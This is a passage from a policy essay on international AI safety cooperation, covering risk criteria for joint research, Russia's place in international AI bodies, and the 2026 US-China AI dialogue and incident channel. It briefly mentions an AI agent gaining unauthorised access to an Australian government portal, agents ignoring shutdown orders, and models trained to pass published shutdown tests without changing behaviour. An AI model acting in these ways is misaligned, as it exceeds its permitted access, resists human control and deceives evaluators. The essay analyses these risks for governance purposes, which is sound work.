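Bucknall and colleagues then apply these criteria to four areas of work. The first is verification, or checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Confirming a known claim rarely makes a model more capable. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, and a partner could design a flaw into the checking method to cheat later. They suggest developing the method openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory using only agreed sensors.

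Protocols are written procedures, such as a shared definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting a model from theft. They mostly record what everyone already knows, so there is little to leak or steal. The danger is political, because governments and companies may push for standards that favour their own products.

Shared infrastructure ranges from testing software to a joint computing cluster. A cluster could help a rival train better models, and either partner could tamper with it. Testing software such as Britain's Inspect is much less risky.

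Evaluations measure what a model can do and how it behaves. Testers often try to draw out a model's full ability, and a rival could use their techniques to improve its own systems. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. A test of cyberattacks may reveal which weaknesses worry the testers, and joint testing may give a partner privileged access to a model. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less risk.

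Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on, but they don't advise against cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations. The four areas are broad, so the particular project often matters more than the area it falls under. For example, inspecting computer chips counts as verification, but it could reveal far more than an evaluation such as a joint test for bias.

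The framework also has three limitations for Russia. It includes no estimate of the benefits of cooperation, uses the United States and China as its main example, and leaves out the danger to the researchers. A project could meet all four criteria and still bring a Russian participant to the attention of the FSB.

### A fix, a certificate and a dangerous test

The criteria give quite different results for three kinds of safety work:

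| Possible harm | Fix to an open library | Robustness certificate | Test for dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances AI everywhere | Hardly at all | Slightly, by making models easier to deploy | Possibly, by drawing out hidden abilities |
| Helps a rival more | Unlikely, since everyone gets the fix | Possibly, in military systems | Yes, if the rival lacked a way to measure progress |
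| Exposes sensitive information | The flaw itself, until users update | Only when applied to a sensitive system | Often |
| Lets a partner do harm | A hidden backdoor | A false proof, which others can check | Tampering with the test or the model |

A team like the one at ISP RAS that found errors in PyTorch and TensorFlow can send the developers a file that crashes the program. The developers can run the file to confirm the error, then either review the proposed fix or write their own. Writing their own removes the risk of a hidden backdoor in the Russian code. If they ignore the report, the flaw stays in everyone's software and the Russian team still knows about it. So a project that can't lawfully accept code from a sanctioned institute should at least find a lawful way to receive its bug reports.

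Readers can check the mathematics of a method like CC-Cert and run it on their own models, so they don't need to trust its inventors. The military risk is small but real, because a guarantee that a classifier still works when an image is rotated or darkened would be useful for a drone that has to recognise vehicles. NeurIPS refuses research whose main purpose is to make weapons more lethal, but the rule would allow a general certification method. It is reasonable to publish the method but would be foolish to publish results for a particular military system, because they would show an enemy which conditions might confuse the system.

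A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may need questions whose correct answers are dangerous. Rivals could still share the software that runs the questions, the statistical methods and perhaps an overall score. Monoid's students in Moscow already learn to use Inspect, and they don't need the British institute's most sensitive questions for that. Bucknall and colleagues also point to early work on secure test environments that keep the questions private.

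A test of whether an agent complies with a shutdown order would be easier to share, because it doesn't require knowledge of weapons. Its main weakness is that developers could train a model to pass the published version without making it more likely to stop in other situations.

### Restriction or exchange?

Some people favour restrictions even when a particular result is harmless. AIN.UA's *EACL 2023 conference welcomes representatives of sanctioned Russian companies* (2023) reported that the Ukrainian entrepreneur Denis Dovgopoliy had criticised EACL, a European conference on language technology, for admitting people from sanctioned Russian companies. Sanctions are supposed to penalise Russia for invading Ukraine, while a place on the programme gives a company prestige. Outsiders also can't easily tell what else a Moscow laboratory does for the state. Another risk of joint projects is that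 Russian partners may have to register their plans in a database that the FSB can read.

The security argument is weaker for published papers. NeurIPS papers are free online, so a ban on Skoltech's submissions doesn't stop anyone at Skoltech from reading American research published there. It mainly makes Skoltech's work less visible to Americans and denies its researchers reviews and recognition. Such a ban makes more sense as a punishment than as a way to protect knowledge. Russia's approval rule also limits what research leaves the country, so the two governments are restricting much of the same research for opposite reasons.

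For the sake of safety, this exchange is worth keeping open where readers can check the results themselves, as with proofs, bug reports and reproducible tests. Both governments have good reason to restrict private work on dangerous capabilities. Ordinary joint projects on subjects such as interpretability fall between these. The technical risk may be low, but the Russian partner could face a criminal investigation. Foreign researchers should let that partner decide whether to ask for approval, publish alone or stay out of the project, since the partner is the one who could be prosecuted.

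## Representation in international bodies and agreements

Researchers can share bug reports and proofs across borders without a treaty, but governments that want common tests or mandatory accident reporting have to meet regularly. Russia is absent from several of the groups where they meet.

### Who sits where

| Body | Began | Members | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel of the International AI Safety Report 2026 | Report published in February 2026 | Nominees of 29 named countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Yes | Not named |
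| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | November 2024, renamed in December 2025 | Ten founding members | No | No |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Members appointed in February 2026 | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Two experts | One expert |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | First meeting set for July 2026 | All UN member states | Yes | Yes |
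| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed in July 2025 | Not settled in the proposal | Proposed it | Not settled |
| AI Alliance Network | December 2024 | 28 organisations from 21 countries | Yes | Yes |

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, to which Britain invited China but not Russia. Bengio and colleagues name Ukraine and China, but not Russia or the United States, among the countries that nominated experts for the 2026 panel.

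Members of this panel have limited power because they only give technical feedback on drafts. The writers have more influence over which harms the report covers and how it sorts them. Of the 24 people in the writing group, one works at Concordia AI in Beijing and one at Maastricht University in the Netherlands, while nearly all the others work at British or North American organisations. Two Tsinghua University professors are among the senior advisers. The report's categories are still used well beyond the countries where its writers work, for example by AIST in Japan.

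The network of safety institutes is smaller and more practical. Its members compare methods for testing advanced models. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, so Germany takes part only through the EU. In December 2025 the members replaced "AI safety institutes" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

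The UN bodies are the most inclusive. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss the technology, and limited both to civilian uses. It approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Ukraine abstained. The Russian member is Andrei Neznamov, who runs a centre for human-centred AI at Sberbank.

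American opposition was unsurprising, since White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies at the Security Council in September 2025, according to AI Safety in China. Yet the Russian agency SAPFIR appears to list both UN bodies under "структуры под влиянием США" ("structures under US influence") in its 2026 slides, which is hard to reconcile with the vote. SAPFIR still prepares Russian centres for the Global Dialogue and supports their participation in the UN's AI for Good summit.

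China supports the UN bodies and also wants to create a World AI Cooperation Organization. A Chinese deputy foreign minister said the new organisation could complement the UN bodies, and President Xi Jinping said its purpose was cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. According to AI Safety in China, its timetable, leadership and structure were still unclear in late 2025. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. These partnerships show that China can gather support, but the partner countries are not necessarily members of the new organisation.

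### Russia's own network

SAPFIR explicitly states that Russia wants to go from observer to equal participant, and eventually leader, in international cooperation. It divides countries into three groups: the United States and China, which set the direction; Russia and others with their own AI, which are trying to catch up; and the rest, which follow one of the leaders.

The AI Alliance Network is Russia's main attempt to gather partners outside Western bodies. It launched in Moscow in December 2024 at AI Journey, an annual conference. It had 17 industry associations from 14 countries by June 2025 and added 11 organisations that year, mostly from Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia. Arab News' *AI Alliance Network expands to shape a shared AI future* (2025) describes members as academic centres, trade associations and technology groups. These members don't represent governments,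 so the 21 countries they come from haven't joined the network themselves.

In 2025 the network worked with SAPFIR on a foresight study called AI Horizons, which asked researchers where AI was heading and what deserved priority. The organisers held 21 sessions and 32 interviews, and count over 270 researchers from 36 countries as contributors. Russian AI Alliance's *The International AI Alliance is holding a series of foresight sessions* (2025) describes some of the sessions:

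- In Morocco, researchers from five universities and research organisations attended.
- In the United Arab Emirates, more than 70 scientists came, and Neznamov gave the opening talk.
- In Shenzhen, the Russian delegation included Avetisyan of ISP RAS. The Chinese scientists were cautious at first, then discussed joint experiments on language models that don't use the usual transformer design.
- In Serbia, about 20 scientists agreed that energy use was a critical subject for research.

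If the total of 270 includes everyone who attended, the Emirates session accounts for about a quarter of it. Attending a trade fair session is also a much weaker form of participation than writing or reviewing a report.

Alexander Vedyakhin, who chairs the Russian alliance's supervisory board, says that Western academics have dominated the agenda and left many nations behind. The International AI Safety Report, whose writing group is Anglo-American, is a fair example. But a study that the Russian government organised is also weighted towards one country's perspective, and the researchers from Russia, China, India, Serbia and Vietnam who presented the result could only partly correct for that.

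The three organisations' accounts of the study report no findings on safety. In these accounts, safety shares one of nine or ten research areas with trust and explainability. The Russian AI Alliance's English page calls that area "security, trust, and explainability", translating безопасность as "security". The same page translates управление as "control", which is misleading; HSE avoided this by using "management".

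The areas have affected Russian spending. SAPFIR describes the third round of research centres as working on five directions from the foresight study, and it lists a presidential instruction of January 2026 on using research results in the foresight work. Safety was therefore added to the funding list together with trust and explainability, which suits ISP RAS well. A foreign researcher at a session who worried mainly about loss of control would have had to fit that concern under "security" or "elements of general AI".

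### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China have different ideas of AI safety, and their officials first met specifically to discuss AI in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side, while a regional department of the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. Washington seemed to want a specialised channel for managing risks, while Beijing seemed to value the talks partly as a way to stabilise relations between the two countries.

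In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Formal talks on AI risks then stopped until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

| 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Talks on best practices and on keeping powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue between the two governments, with no stated scope |
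| September, Washington | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| November, Shenzhen | Opposition to global regulation, and human involvement in military decisions | Guarding against AI *anquan* risks and keeping AI under human control |

In May, the United States and China described largely different agendas for their AI dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent talked about misuse and wanted to keep the most capable models away from non-state groups. Trump told Fox News that guardrails were hard to discuss with a competitor, but that he wanted some. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson on promoting AI's development and improving its governance, goals broad enough to cover almost any AI issue.

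By September, China and the United States had agreed on nearly identical wording. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the Chinese and White House versions side by side, and the White House version uses "SI" wherever the Chinese one uses "AI".

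"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but China's published text doesn't use it. People who study loss of control have long used "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans, so they could mistake a dialogue about AI in general for one about their subject.

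The Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes a document that mentions only incidents, risks and benefits, not "safety" or "security". Journalists added the word "safety". The negotiators may have left it out by accident, but the omission spared them an argument over what *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, covers.

In November, *anquan* appeared again in Xinhua's Chinese-language readout of the Shenzhen meeting, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against 人工智能安全风险 (AI *anquan* risks) and keep AI under human control at all times. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) both use "safety" in their headlines, but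 the EconoTimes article refers to "AI security risks" in the sentence below. Because the English wording varies, readers might think Xi had made separate proposals on safety and security.

The readout also uses two different terms for the technology. Xi speaks of 人工智能, the ordinary word for AI, while Trump proposes cooperation on 超级智能, "super intelligence", alongside farm products and energy. The readout does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel.

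Bessent was more specific the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to involve humans in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions" and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human.

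These promises differ in what they allow. If a commander orders an offensive and then lets drones choose their own targets, the first version forbids it, but the last permits it because a human launched the operation. The Chinese readout contains none of the three versions, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

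### Must shared definitions come first?

A near miss at sea lends some support to the case for definitions. In *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), Wang Zhiyuan (2026) retells a CNN story of 18 September about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship during the conflict with Iran that spring. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and had the operation called off.

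Wang suspects that this episode led to the incident channel, because the negotiators met two days after CNN's story. The timing is weak evidence, since neither government has linked the two and they had been planning AI talks since May. The episode is still a good test of what the channel is for.

The chatbot's false report was an accident, but the ship's crew would have seen armed Americans coming aboard. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned in May that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. In such a crisis, the caller most needs to make clear that the harm was unintended, and the word *anquan* alone doesn't do that. Washington could read a message about an "AI *anquan* incident" at a power station as reporting either a fault or an attack.

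The two governments also differ on what counts as an incident. In September 2025 TC260, the Chinese standards committee, issued guidelines on AI emergencies, which AI Safety in China summarises. They cover illegal or harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and rank large-scale misinformation that threatens national security at the most serious level. An official who used them to decide what to report through the channel might include a political rumour spread by a chatbot, which Americans would probably consider irrelevant to them. The guidelines don't mention loss of control, so the official might find no category for an agent that ignored a shutdown order.

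According to Wang, the governments had not settled who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security, or whether one side could set the threshold for reporting alone. Chinese experts are wary of letting one side set it. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanging incident reports and evaluation methods, but says China wouldn't accept a passive role in frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

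One argument for narrow agreements is that broader ones are hard to reach. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Xiao considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers agreements on specific subjects where interests overlap. Older agreements support her view. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that could involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and risk a war. They could agree on how to describe such an incident even though they disagreed about nearly everything else that mattered to their security.

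A rule for AI could be equally specific. Each government might promise to tell the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI agent run from its territory had entered computers in the other country without permission. The rule would apply whether someone had hijacked the agent, trained it badly or lost control of it, and officials would not have to agree on whether the incident was a safety or a security matter before reporting it. An event like the OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026 would qualify if it happened between parties to such a deal.

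The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits, because an AI agent's break-in, unlike a detonation, may go unnoticed. The drafters would also have to define "agent" and decide when a government counts as having learned of something that only a company knows. So narrow agreements need definitions too, but only of the words in the rule. Xiao lists dialogue on terminology as a narrow subject, alongside incident communication and joint exercises, and that classification seems right.

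No definition would force a government to report an embarrassing incident. The public learned about the cargo ship from the press, and an American official might have kept quiet even under a perfectly worded rule. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regularly reporting minor incidents would build that habit at little risk, and each side would learn early whether the other understood the categories the same way.

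Agreements can also be too loose to matter. In early September both countries signed the Carolina Principles, which discourage new AI-specific laws except for "novel considerations", according to Domino Theory. China has issued several sets of AI rules and can claim that the subject of each is novel. Both countries could sign easily because the principles didn't require either to change anything.

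A stronger argument for settling concepts first is that governments have to choose which acts to regulate, and rivals will choose those that worry both of them. In September Xi spoke of guarding against the misuse of AI, which was close to Bessent's concern in May, and the talks could easily stay limited to misuse. A government that has no category for an agent resisting shutdown is unlikely to propose a rule about one. A shared list of harms, such as the one in the International AI Safety Report, helps governments choose what to regulate even when they rank the harms differently. CICIR, a Chinese state think tank on foreign policy, cited that report in May when it argued that managing AI risks had become a global issue.

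International work on AI safety therefore seems to need a shared list of harms and precise rules for particular acts, but not a shared conception of safety. Joint testing doesn't seem to need one either. Two institutes can't compare "safety scores" if one score includes answers to political questions, but they can compare how often an agent stops within ten seconds of being told to. They have to agree on the test, but each can decide for itself how much the result matters.

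### Should Russia have a seat?

Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to include Russia. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, proposes extending the American and Chinese commitment on human control to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia. Russia's arsenal is as large as America's, and the case for including it doesn't depend on the quality of its language models, because a false warning from a mediocre system could be as dangerous as one from the best system.

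AI incidents are another reason to include Russian institutions. A Russian company can lose track of a foreign open model it runs as an agent, just as an American company can, and the owner of any system the agent damages will need a contact in Moscow. ISP RAS is also skilled at finding flaws in widely used software. Exclusion leaves Russian institutions meeting mainly in their own network, where they have less reason to learn what others mean by "alignment."

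The first argument against giving Russia a seat is its war in Ukraine. A seat confers prestige, and SAPFIR openly hopes that Russia will lead. Ukraine nominates experts to the panel of the International AI Safety Report, and its nominee could reasonably object to working beside someone from a Russian state bank. In 2023, Russia also suspended its participation in New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, which weakens confidence in any new promise it makes.

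Confidentiality matters more in the network of institutes than at the UN. Its members may discuss how to elicit dangerous abilities from a model and which safeguards fail, and Russian participants would answer to a state whose agencies conduct cyberattacks on several of the members. Including independent Russian researchers instead wouldn't solve this problem, because they may need the security service's approval to take part. The other members also lose fairly little for now by leaving Russia out, since SAPFIR itself counts Russia among the countries trying to catch up.

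Whether Russia should take part depends on the body or agreement. One Russian among 40 experts on a UN panel that assesses civilian AI can't do much harm and may carry ideas between Russia and the rest of the panel. Russia should be able to join a nuclear commitment and an incident channel because those exist to manage dangerous rivals. It has a weak claim to join confidential testing while the war continues.

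Even a nuclear commitment would need careful drafting in Russian. The obvious translation of "human control" uses контроль, which often means checking or monitoring, as in a factory inspection. A system that launched missiles by itself while an officer watched a screen might satisfy a promise of контроль. Drafters could avoid this by writing that a person must give the order to launch.
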